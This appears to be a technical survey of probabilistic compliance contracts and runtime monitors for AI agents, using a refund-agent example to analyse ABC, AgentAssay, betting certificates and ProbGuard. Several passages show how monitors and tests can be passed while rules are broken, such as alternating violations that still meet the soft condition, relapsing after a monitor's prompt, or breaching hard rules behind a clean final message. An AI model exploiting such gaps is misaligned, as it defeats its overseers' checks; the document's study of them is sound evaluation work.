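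The soft score treats all soft rules as interchangeable. With four rules and δ = 0.25, the agent can omit the order number from every reply and still meet the condition, provided it follows the other three rules. Setting δ to 0 prevents this but makes the condition stricter than requiring the agent to repair violations of each rule separately. If the agent's replies alternate between lacking the number and being too long, it repairs each violation one reply later, yet the score never returns to 1. A shop that cares about one soft rule more than the others should probably give that rule its own condition.

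Both inequalities have counterparts in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for stating how likely a random system is to behave in a certain way over time. Bhardwaj writes the hard condition as `P≥p [G (C_hard = 1)]`, where G means "always", and the soft one as `P≥p [G (C_soft < 1 − δ ⇒ F≤k (C_soft ≥ 1 − δ))]`, where F≤k means "within k steps". Strictly, the second formula belongs to the larger logic PCTL*, because PCTL doesn't allow one time operator directly inside another. The translation is useful because programs called model checkers can calculate such probabilities, but they need a model of the agent with a finite number of states.

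### Which sessions the probability covers

The definition conditions on the preconditions but doesn't specify the distribution behind P. For the refund agent, chance enters in at least three ways. The language model samples its words, so the same request can lead to different sessions. Customers differ in what they ask for and how insistent they are. The environment varies too, since databases time out and staff may take an hour to approve a payment.

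It matters a great deal which of these sources p includes. Suppose 95% of customers are ordinary, and the agent breaks a hard rule in 0.1% of their sessions. The other 5% pressure the agent, and it breaks a hard rule in 10% of their sessions. The overall probability of hard compliance is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.994, which meets a target of 0.99. If the share of customers who pressure the agent rises to 20%, the probability falls to 0.979 and the agent misses the target, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

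*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse after an update, fixes the input and treats the trace as a random draw from the agent's possible responses to it. Each test case then has its own probability, which in the example would be 0.999 for a typical ordinary request and 0.90 for a typical pushy one. The probability for the shop's business as a whole also depends on the mix of customers. In the sequel to ABC, Bhardwaj and colleagues require a certificate to name the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents behind its figure, and they make no claim beyond that scope.

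Conditioning on the preconditions also excludes sessions in which they fail. The refund contract requires a logged-in customer, so a session without one counts as neither a success nor a failure. An agent could therefore satisfy the contract with p = 1 even if it pays refunds to anyone who hasn't logged in. To prevent this, the surrounding software has to refuse to start a session when a precondition fails.

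### From one step to a whole session

The probability p refers to whole sessions, whereas developers often measure the share of individual steps that comply. If each step complies with probability q, independently of the others, a session of T steps complies throughout with probability q^T. With q = 0.99, that is 0.818 over the refund agent's 20 steps and 0.366 over 100 steps, so nearly two out of three 100-step sessions contain a violation.

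For an agent to have a 0.99 probability of complying throughout a 20-step session, its probability of complying at each step must be q = 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995, which allows on average about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

These conversions depend on independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a classical pair of bounds for the chance that several agents all succeed, whatever the dependence between them. The same bounds apply to the steps of one session:

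`max(0, 1 − T(1 − q)) ≤ P[all T steps comply] ≤ q`

For q = 0.99 and T = 100, the bounds allow p to be anything from 0 to 0.99. If every session contains exactly one violation, at a random step, p is 0 even though each step complies with probability 0.99. If the agent instead breaks a rule at every step in 1% of sessions and never in the rest, p is 0.99. Real agents are probably closer to the second case than independence would suggest, because a confusing request or an early mistake stays in the conversation and can cause further mistakes. A developer can therefore infer very little about long sessions from a per-step figure of 0.99 alone, and has to count whole sessions to estimate p.

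Dependence between steps matters much less for demanding targets, where the difficulty is reaching a high enough q. The lower bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.99 over 20 steps when q = 0.9995, however the violations cluster, and independent violations would require almost exactly the same q.

### How much the soft condition lets through

The soft condition limits how long each lapse lasts but not how often lapses occur. Suppose k = 3 and δ = 0, and the refund agent replies to the customer at every step of a 20-step session. It leaves the order number out of three replies, includes it in the fourth, and repeats this pattern until the session ends. A compliant reply follows every violation within three steps, so the agent meets the soft condition with probability p = 1, even though 15 of its 20 replies break the rule.

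More generally, the condition allows up to k violations in a row before each compliant step, so an agent can be in violation for k/(k + 1) of the session. This is two thirds for k = 2 and three quarters for k = 3. If k equals the number of steps in the session, an agent that complies only at the last step still meets the condition.

A far better agent, one that includes the number in 96 of 100 replies, can fail if the four bad replies come in a row, because the first is not repaired within three steps. An agent whose only bad reply is its last also fails, whatever k is, because the session ends before the agent can repair it.

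The alternating pattern could plausibly arise if a model corrects its reply whenever the monitor prompts it again, then returns to its earlier behaviour once the prompt is a few messages old. The monitor would record a series of successful recoveries even though most of the replies the customer saw were bad.

Some descriptions of ABC use a stricter condition, under which the soft score may never fall more than δ below 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues explicitly reject this reading because it would leave no room for recovery. A milder remedy would be to keep the deadline and also limit the total share of steps in violation, for instance to 10%. The alternating agent would then fail. The agent with four bad replies in 100 would still fail because of the deadline, unless the shop also increased k.

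### What recovery does to the odds

Bhardwaj argues for recovery with a lemma. Let q again be the probability that a step complies, independently of the other steps, and let r be the probability that recovery repairs a violation within the allowed window. Without recovery, a session of T steps stays compliant with probability q^T. With recovery, the probability that the agent repairs every violation is at least:

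`1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)`

The proof begins with the probability of an unrepaired violation at a single step. For this to happen, the agent must break a rule, which has probability 1 − q, and recovery must then fail, which has probability 1 − r, so the probability of both is (1 − q)(1 − r). By the union bound, the probability of an unrepaired violation at one or more of the T steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step.

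In Bhardwaj's example, q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100. The probability is 0.366 without recovery, and the bound with recovery is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay.

The improvement is real under these assumptions, but the linear decay comes from the union bound. If the steps and the recovery attempts are all independent, no approximation is needed. Each step avoids an unrepaired violation with probability 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r), so the exact value for the session is:

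`(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T`

This is still exponential. For Bhardwaj's numbers it comes to 0.9995^100, or 0.951, which is very close to the bound of 0.95. The gap grows in longer sessions.

| Steps T | Without recovery, exact | With recovery, exact | With recovery, union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.606 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | nearly 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

Recovery with r = 0.95 reduces the rate of failures per step by a factor of 20, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. A session of 2,000 steps with recovery is thus about as reliable as one of 100 steps without it. Compliance still decays in the same way, only more slowly. For the agent without recovery, the union bound gives a "linear" guarantee of 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0 over 100 steps. Unlike the exact formula, however, the union bound remains valid when failures at different steps depend on each other.

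The gain also depends heavily on r. With r = 0.17, the rate of the weakest model in ABC's trials, and the other numbers unchanged, the exact value over 100 steps is 0.43, not much better than 0.366.

Another problem with comparing 0.366 and 0.95 is that they measure different things. The first is the probability that no violation occurs, and the second is the probability that every violation is repaired. If steps were independent, the step after a violation would comply with probability 0.99 anyway. With k = 1, an agent with no recovery mechanism would therefore pass the soft condition in 98% of 100-step sessions, more than in the example with recovery.

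A recovery mechanism matters when a violation persists until something corrects it. For example, when the refund agent leaves out the order number, `last_reply` stays wrong until the agent writes a better reply. Consecutive steps are then not independent, and q has to mean the probability that no new violation starts at a step. If q is read this way, the lemma's lower bound makes sense for soft rules. It doesn't help with hard rules, because ABC has no recovery for them. An agent with a per-step hard compliance of 0.99 still has only a 0.366 probability of complying with the hard rules at all of 100 independent steps.

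### Earlier contracts with probabilities

Engineers of physical systems had added probabilities to contracts well before ABC, and they put them in different places. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, attach them to the individual tests. One of their examples is a room whose temperature must be comfortable with a confidence above 80% at any time of day. The difference from ABC lies in the order of "always" and "with probability":

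`Li and colleagues: always ( P[test holds now] ≥ p )`

`ABC: P[ test always holds ] ≥ p`

If each of an agent's steps complies independently with probability 0.99, the agent meets the first requirement for p = 0.99 in a session of any length. Over 100 steps, it meets the second only for p up to about 0.366, the probability that all 100 steps comply. The first requirement would suit a rule such as "at any moment, the answer on screen is very likely correct", but it is too weak for a rule that must hold at every step.

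Li and colleagues chose their form partly because it makes the calculations manageable. They can translate a contract into an optimisation problem and use standard solvers either to check the contract or to produce a controller that satisfies it, for example in an aircraft's power network. This requires equations for how the system's next state depends on its current state, the control input and random noise, and nobody has such equations for a language model talking to a customer.

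In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), a contract specifies whether each input is probabilistic or non-deterministic. A non-deterministic input can take any permitted value, with no probabilities assigned. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* makes a similar distinction using interactive Markov chains, a type of random process. The shop could then treat database failures as random, with a rate taken from its logs, and its customers' behaviour as non-deterministic. ABC's single P cannot represent non-deterministic inputs.

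*Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications* (Hampus and Nyberg, 2024) deals with systems in which engineers divide the specification among components. *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, also by Hampus and Nyberg, defines a contract in a way that resembles ABC's hard condition. The contract `P≥p(A, G)` consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and p applies to the whole course of events, not to single moments. But the guarantee must hold with probability at least p for every sequence of inputs that meets the assumption, so a good average is not enough. In the example with the pushy customers, the average was 0.994, but under this definition the shop could claim at most 0.90 if those customers' inputs meet the assumption, and less if some particular message defeats the agent more often.

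Their example with two generators shows why the stricter definition is useful. The main generator delivers at least 1 kilowatt for the first 6 hours with probability 0.7 or more. If it has run for at least 3 hours, the backup covers the first 2 hours after it fails, with probability 0.8 or more. Together they must supply power for 7 hours with a probability above 0.45. Because the backup's figure holds for every history of the main generator that meets the assumption, multiplying the two probabilities gives a guarantee of at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If 0.8 were only an average, the backup's failures might be concentrated in the cases where the main generator lasts 6 hours, and the guarantee would fall to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.50. Hampus and Nyberg's algorithm checks only the average version, so it can confirm 0.45 but would return "unknown" for a target of 0.55.

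A guarantee over every permitted input is much harder to obtain for language models, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the messages a customer might send. ABC's average is easier to estimate, which may be reason enough to use it, as long as readers know which mix of customers it comes from.

Readers also need to know which definition a figure uses, because the same notation can have different meanings. *AgentAssay* attributes to ABC a version of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction in which all three parameters have changed. There, an agent complies if its observed rate of satisfaction over k consecutive observations exceeds p and its drift score stays below δ. So k is now the sample size instead of a deadline for repairs, and δ limits drift instead of setting the tolerance for broken soft rules. Most importantly, p is now a threshold for an observed frequency. With k = 3 and p = 0.9, an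 agent passes if it complies three times in a row, and an agent that complies only half the time will do that in one case out of eight.

*AgentAssay* also includes a proposition that passing a test implies (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, up to a statistical error. The proof sketch covers the rate of satisfaction but not the limit on drift, and the evaluator grades only the agent's final output. A refund agent that issues the refund before looking up the order, then ends with a faultless message, could breach ABC's hard condition in every session and still pass.

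## How many test sessions does a guarantee need?

A shop that wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its refund agent keeps all hard rules in at least 99% of sessions needs 299 test sessions with no violations. With one violation, it needs 473. These numbers follow from elementary probability, but they assume that the sessions are independent, that they resemble the sessions the claim is about, and that the shop decided when to stop testing before it saw any results.

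### Sessions without a violation

If an agent complies with probability p in each session, independently of the other sessions, it completes n sessions without a violation with probability p^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 299, this is 0.0495. An agent below the 99% target therefore has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 sessions without a violation, so such a run supports the claim that p ≥ 0.99 at 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the test, not the individual agent. If a company tests 100 agents that all fall just short of the target, about five will pass.

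The same calculation works for other targets and, with a few more terms, for runs with violations.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Sessions with no violation | Sessions with one | Sessions with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| p ≥ 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| p ≥ 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A handy rule is that a flawless run needs about 3/(1 − p) sessions, so each additional nine multiplies the cost by ten.

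An agent has to be considerably better than the target to pass reliably. With a true p of 0.995, it completes 299 sessions without a violation only 22% of the time. Even with 0.999, it fails about one test in four.

The price of a session varies widely. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so 299 sessions would cost roughly 1,500 to 4,500 dollars. In the main experiment on ABC, each session was a six-turn conversation and cost Bhardwaj less than one cent.

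But that experiment was small for a guarantee. It included 30 sessions per model under the contract, and GPT-5.2 kept every hard rule in all of them. Thirty flawless sessions support only p ≥ 0.905, while Bhardwaj suggests 0.99 for safety-critical agents. Even 0.905 is generous, because the 30 sessions were three runs each of ten tasks. If the task largely determines whether the agent complies, the repeats add little information, and ten flawless tasks support only p ≥ 0.74.

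Sessions that run close together can also depend on each other, for instance if a database outage affects several in a row. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such clustering in the data for the sequel to ABC and found that, in the worst case, it reduced the information in the data by about 13%. A shop with equally clustered sessions would therefore need about 344 sessions instead of 299. The check compares sessions by the order in which they ran, so it might not reveal repeated tasks.

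### The exact bound and Hoeffding's bound

When some sessions contain violations, the shop can calculate the highest p that the data support. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, does this exactly. If s of n sessions comply, the lower bound L is the solution of:

`P[ at least s of n sessions comply, if p = L ] = 0.05`

If p were below L, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. For a flawless run, the equation reduces to L^n = 0.05, which is the calculation behind the 299. If 297 of 300 sessions comply, the observed rate is 0.99 but the bound is 0.974. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this bound as their certificate whenever they have run and scored the complete system. The bound is valid at any sample size and assumes only that the sessions are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

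Hoeffding's bound from 1963 is simpler but needs more data. It limits the chance that the observed rate p̂ is far from the true p:

`P[ |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)`

To estimate p to within ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 sessions when rounded up.

Hoeffding's number is so large because the formula has to cover every possible p, including 0.5, where results vary most. A single session's outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. By the usual normal approximation, about 380 sessions are enough to estimate p to within 0.01 for an agent near 0.99. That is about 2% of Hoeffding's number, and it doesn't require a sequential method.

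### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, saves sessions by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. The shop first chooses two values of p to tell apart, such as p₀ = 0.90, which is too low, and p₁ = 0.95, which is good enough. It also chooses two error rates, here both 5%, where α is the chance of certifying an agent with p = 0.90 and β is the chance of rejecting one with p = 0.95.

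The test then keeps a running total that starts at zero:

1. After a compliant session, add ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054.
2. After a session with a violation, add ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.693.
3. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 19 = 2.944, stop and certify the agent.
4. If it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.944, stop and reject the agent.
5. Otherwise, run another session.

An agent that never fails passes after 55 sessions. Each violation means it needs about 13 more compliant sessions to pass, and five violations at the very start lead to rejection.

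If p is really 0.95, the total rises on average by 0.95 × 0.0541 − 0.05 × 0.6931 = 0.0167 per session. The test ends near +2.944 with probability 0.95 and near −2.944 with probability 0.05, so the average final total is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0167 gives an expected length of about 159 sessions. For an agent with p = 0.90, the expected length is about 128 sessions. The expected length is greatest between these two values, at about 231 sessions for p = 0.928, and a single run can last much longer.

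A certificate from this test supports p > 0.90. It doesn't show that p is at least 0.95, because agents with p between those values also pass fairly often.

### Does the sequential test replace 18,445 sessions with 300?

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that at ε = 0.01 the sequential test needs about 300 sessions, compared with Hoeffding's 18,445, which would be a saving of more than 98%, but the two numbers are for different tasks. Hoeffding's 18,445 sessions estimate an unknown p to within 0.01, whatever its value. A sequential test decides between two values of p rather than estimating it, and the comparison doesn't specify which two values the 300 sessions are meant to separate. A number in the low hundreds is typical of a coarse choice such as 0.90 against 0.95.

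A fair comparison gives both methods the same question. For 0.90 against 0.95 with both error rates at 5%, the normal approximation for a test of fixed size gives:

`n ≈ ( 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) )² / 0.05² ≈ 290`

The shop would run 290 sessions and certify the agent if at least 270 of them complied. The sequential test needs about 159 sessions on average for a good agent, 45% fewer. The table shows the same calculation for a wider and a narrower gap.

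| Values to separate, both errors 5% | Fixed number of sessions | Sequential test, expected sessions at the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.95 | about 90 | about 52 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | about 290 | about 159 |
| 0.94 and 0.95 | about 5,600 | about 2,800 |

The sequential test saves roughly half the sessions in each case, which is substantial but much less than 98%. The gap between the two values affects the number of sessions far more than the choice of test does. When the gap is only 0.01, as the comparison with ε = 0.01 suggests, even the sequential test needs thousands of sessions at this level of reliability.

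### Stopping when the dashboard looks good

A fixed-size bound is valid only if the shop chose the number of sessions in advance. Suppose it plans 299 sessions to test the claim p ≥ 0.99 and sees one violation. The table above allows one violation in 473 sessions, so the shop adds 174 more. If a second violation occurs, it extends the test to 628. Each of the three checks has a 5% error rate on its own, but an agent with a true p of 0.99 now has three chances to pass. Its chance of having passed is 5.0% at the first check, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third. If the shop keeps extending the test, it will eventually certify such an agent, though this may take a very long time.

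Starting over after a failure is also a problem. A developer who sees a violation may change a word in the prompt and begin a new count of 299. If the change makes no difference and p remains 0.99, a run of 299 sessions without a violation will eventually occur, on average after about 1,900 sessions, and the report on that run would show 299 out of 299.

Wald's test allows a check after every session, but the team has to keep testing until the total reaches one of the two boundaries. If the team stops earlier because the total looks promising, the error rates no longer apply.

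### Betting against an unreliable agent

To allow a team to stop whenever it likes, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a method from the statistics of betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the agent's reliability is at most p₀. After R sessions the gambler's wealth is:

`E_R = (1 + λ₁(y₁ − p₀)) × (1 + λ₂(y₂ − p₀)) × … × (1 + λ_R(y_R − p₀))`

Here y is 1 for a compliant session and 0 for a session with a violation. The bet size λ must lie between 0 and 1/p₀, and the gambler must choose λ before seeing the session's outcome. The agent gets its certificate when the wealth first reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

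If the agent's chance of complying is at most p₀, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The theorem covers the whole game, so the team can check the results after every session and stop at any time.

With p₀ = 0.90 and a constant bet of λ = 0.556, a compliant session multiplies the wealth by 1.056 and a violation halves it. In the following run, the agent breaks a rule once.

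| Sessions so far | What happened | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1.00 |
| 30 | 30 compliant sessions | 5.06 |
| 31 | one violation | 2.53 |
| 60 | 29 more compliant sessions | 12.14 |
| 70 | 10 more compliant sessions | 20.85, certificate |

With this bet, the logarithm of the wealth is exactly Wald's running total for 0.90 against 0.95. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the two match for any p₀ and p₁ if λ = (p₁ − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)). Wald's test would have certified this agent one session earlier because its threshold is 19 instead of 20. The betting method has no lower boundary, so a bad agent usually remains uncertified.

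Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on simulated agents with a true reliability of exactly p₀ = 0.8, so any certificate was an error. They ran 8,000 streams of 500 sessions for each of six bet sizes. The highest error rate was 0.0471, below the permitted 0.05.

A poor bet size can delay or prevent a deserved certificate, but it doesn't make false certificates more likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with average times to certification that range from 14.6 sessions for their largest bet, λ = 1.2375, to 403.9 for their smallest, λ = 0.125. These times match the simulation above, in which no agent deserved a certificate, so they measure how quickly false certificates appeared and are a misleading guide to choosing a bet. With the largest bet, a single violation destroys 99% of the wealth, and the agent can hardly pass unless its first 14 sessions are flawless. An agent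 with a true reliability of 0.90 does this only 23% of the time. With λ = 0.625, which suits such an agent, the certificate takes about 80 sessions.

A shop that doesn't know how good its agent is can split the starting wealth across several bet sizes. With five equal shares, the total is always at least a fifth of what the best of the five sizes would have produced alone, and the error guarantee stays the same.

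### What the betting certificate leaves open

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the betting method needs no independence assumption. This is true for the claim the method tests, which is that in every session the chance of compliance, given everything that happened before, is at most p₀. The paper gives a counterexample to show that this differs from claiming that the agent complies in at most a share p₀ of sessions overall.

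Suppose a coin toss before the first session fixes a hidden setting that makes the agent comply in every session if the coin lands heads and in none if it lands tails. Before the toss, the probability of compliance in each session is 0.5, which doesn't exceed p₀ = 0.5. But if the coin lands heads and λ = 1, the wealth grows by half in each session and reaches 1.5⁸ = 25.6 after eight. The agent therefore gets a certificate with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05.

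The theorem still holds, because after the first compliant session the chance of compliance in the next one is 1, which is above p₀. But the certificate covers only the case in which the coin landed heads. For the shop, heads could correspond to a test week in which no difficult customers happened to call. The shop can't use the betting method to learn what would have happened in another week, so it still has to spread its tests over the conditions it cares about.

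A certificate is also useless as a sign of the agent's current condition. It rejects the claim that reliability was at or below p₀ in every session, which means only that reliability was higher in at least one, and the agent may have become worse since. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately made the certificate permanent. In one test, a simulated agent earned it at session 14 and later failed 340 times in a row, and the certificate remained valid throughout. This permanence follows from Ville's theorem, which concerns whether the wealth ever reaches the threshold.

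The shop can handle this by opening a second account on the day of certification that bets in the opposite direction. For example, a violation could double this account's wealth and a compliant session multiply it by 0.89, which is a fair bet against an agent with p = 0.90. Five violations in a row would bring the wealth to 32, enough to withdraw the certificate. A new model version or a different mix of customers requires new tests in any case.

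### Testing an agent after an update

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay*, the framework for testing agents after an update, uses three test results instead of the usual two. It runs the same test case n times and calculates a 95% interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a threshold θ, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval contains θ, the result is "inconclusive" and the team needs more runs.

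In Bhardwaj's example, θ is 0.85 and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The result is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a narrow pass after 200. *AgentAssay* normally uses the Wilson interval, an approximation whose lower end is 0.851 for 180 successes in 200 runs. Bhardwaj bases the formal guarantee on the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is 0.8498, so under that interval the result would still be inconclusive after 200 runs.

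*AgentAssay* detects a decline by comparing the new version with the old one. It reports a failure only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum δ. Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 with 90% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. Rare violations require many more runs. Detecting a rise in the share of bad sessions from 1% to 2% takes about 2,500 runs of each version.

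Even these numbers are too optimistic for the rule as written. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time and the software doesn't report a failure, so the chance of detection is about 50%, not 90%. Bhardwaj's proof sketch considers only the significance test and overlooks the requirement that the observed drop reach δ. A team can avoid the problem by setting δ well below the smallest drop it wants to catch.

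*AgentAssay* also includes Wald's test, but reverses the burden of proof by treating the agent as good until there is evidence of a decline. With θ = 0.90 and δ = 0.10, a pass is evidence that reliability is above 0.80, not that it is at least 0.90. This may be enough for a quick check before an update, but it is a weak basis for a certificate.

Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78% in an evaluation with 7,605 trials on five models. Another technique turns each trace into a short list of numbers, a "behavioural fingerprint", and tests whether the typical fingerprint has changed. It detected 86% of changes in a setting where counting passes and failures detected none. However, a changed fingerprint shows only that the agent behaves differently, and the new behaviour may be just as compliant.

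All these tests require independent runs, and each result applies to one test case. A team that tests 50 cases also has to correct for the number of tests, because otherwise some agents will pass or fail by chance.

### Limiting errors among the answers an agent releases

A company can let an agent act only when its estimated reliability is above a threshold and send the other cases to a human, instead of certifying everything the agent does. Conformal risk control is a family of methods for setting that threshold. The original version tunes the threshold on a separate set of past cases to keep the expected error rate below a chosen limit. It assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which fails if the model changes during use.

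Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, combine this idea with betting to handle models that a company keeps updating. Their main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check, such as one on drug dosage. The model answers each question five times, and the uncertainty score is based on how often the answers agree. The method keeps one betting account for each of 15 possible thresholds on this score. For a 5% limit, a released answer counts as −0.05 if it passes the check and +0.95 if it fails, and a withheld answer counts as 0. An account grows when its threshold would have kept errors below the limit. The hospital then uses the most permissive threshold with a certificate, or releases nothing if no threshold has one.

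Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the error rate among released answers stays below the limit plus a margin at every point in time. The margin shrinks as the hospital releases more answers, but includes an allowance for changes in the model. The proof requires that the model and its scores change only between rounds, that less confident answers fail more often, and that the set of safe thresholds doesn't shift too quickly. The check must also be deterministic, so the results don't cover a language model used as a judge.

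On eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 480 simulated streams. At the limits chosen for the main comparison, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers, depending on the data. Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in deliberately difficult orders to imitate sudden changes in use. The limit held in all 160 of these streams, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the abstract's claim that it released some answers in every setting.

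The method is most useful when an answer is released before its check finishes, for example because the check is slow. If the hospital can finish the check first, it can withhold every answer that fails, as a monitor blocks a forbidden refund.

When an agent takes many steps per session, a 5% limit on individual actions is much weaker than a 5% limit on sessions. To certify whole sessions, the shop would have to treat each session as one release and decide before the first step whether the agent should handle it.

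## Can a violation be predicted from a model of the agent?

A certificate describes an agent's sessions as a whole but doesn't show which session is about to go wrong. Several groups therefore learn a probabilistic model of the agent from recorded traces, use it to estimate the risk of a violation at each step, and intervene when the risk is too high. These models can warn early, but their warnings are often imprecise. In one test, the strictest setting prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes but kept the agent from finishing 82% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

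### From traces to a risk estimate

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind in *ProbGuard* (2025), first released as *Pro2Guard* (2025). The monitor represents the agent as a Markov chain, which is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the agent got there.

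An expert defines the states by choosing a few yes/no tests relevant to a safety rule. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove for too long, the tests are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether its absence has exceeded the limit. Each combination of answers is one symbolic state, so n tests give at most 2ⁿ states, and ProbGuard drops the impossible ones. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state.

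A model of the refund agent needs only four states: "start", "order looked up", "forbidden refund" and "done". A failed lookup returns the agent to "start". Suppose the shop has recorded 920 complete sessions without a monitor and counted every move between states.

| From | Order looked up | Forbidden refund | Start | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (1,000 visits) | 900 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Order looked up (900 visits) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 891 |

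Dividing each transition count by the number of visits to the state it starts from gives the transition probabilities. From the start, the agent moves to "order looked up" with probability 0.90, to "forbidden refund" with 0.02, and back to the start with 0.08. After a lookup, it makes a forbidden refund with probability 0.01 and finishes properly with 0.99.

The chance x of a breach from the start then follows from one equation:

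`x = 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08x`

The agent can commit the breach immediately, commit it after a lookup, or return to the start and face the same risk again. Solving for x, the probability of an eventual breach from the start, gives 0.029/0.92, or about 3.2%. ProbGuard uses the model checker PRISM for this calculation and works with the probability that the agent stays safe. For the refund agent, this is 96.8% at the start and 99% after a lookup.

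At each step, ProbGuard intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ. It can halt the agent, call a human, or add an alert about the rule and the risky transition to the prompt. With θ = 0.98, the shop's monitor would intervene at the start of every session and never after a lookup. With θ = 0.95, it would never intervene. No threshold can single out the riskier sessions at the start, because every session begins in the same state.

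Rare violations may be missing from the recorded traces. If the true risk is 3.2%, there is a 38% chance that 30 sessions contain no breach, and simple counting then estimates the risk as zero. ProbGuard avoids this by adding 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, a method called Laplace smoothing. If the 30 sessions include three failed lookups and no breach, the smoothed estimate is 6.2%, which is almost twice the true risk and comes entirely from the added counts.

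### What the guarantee covers

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call a learned chain "probably approximately correct" if it meets this condition:

`P[ |p̂_safe − p_safe| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ`

Here p_safe is the probability that the agent's true Markov chain never reaches the forbidden state, and p̂_safe is the same probability in the learned chain. The outer probability is over the random choice of training traces. The permitted chance of a bad estimate is δ, which is unrelated to ABC's tolerance for broken soft rules.

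With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces, depending on the household task. Small errors in the transition probabilities can grow into large errors in the final result, and the smoothed version of the guarantee has to allow for this. In their driving tests, the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so errors could grow so much that the smoothed version is impractical. They use plain frequencies there instead, which require 185 to 1,016 traces, but the guarantee then covers only the single property that the monitor checks.

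All the experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, which is too few for the guarantee to apply to any of the tested models. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to see whether the monitor is useful with little data.

A margin of 10 points would also be too wide for the refund agent, because an estimate of 96.8% would be compatible with a true value of 87%. The smallest number above, 185, comes from Hoeffding's bound with ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the bound requires the 18,445 sessions from the previous section.

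The chain doesn't reduce the number of sessions needed for a certificate either. Of the shop's 920 sessions, 20 + 9 = 29 ended in a breach, and 29/920 is the same 3.2% that the equation gave. The two figures always agree if the shop estimates the chain's probabilities as plain frequencies from complete sessions that begin in the same state, even if the Markov assumption is false. A shop that only wants to know how often sessions fail can therefore count the breaches and use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. The chain adds an estimate for a session already in progress, but that estimate does depend on the Markov assumption.

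### Warnings, false alarms and lost tasks

The driving tests used the simulator of Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and has no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning in each of seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. At θ = 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with three of them less than a second ahead. The 0.01-second warning came too late to be useful, since one check takes about 0.1 seconds.

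On safe drives in six other scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but it flagged 75% of the drives at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. The longest reported warning time, 38.66 seconds, comes from the 0.7 setting, at which the monitor can't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns of the table compare each setting with the agent without a monitor.

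| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks | Unsafe outcomes prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
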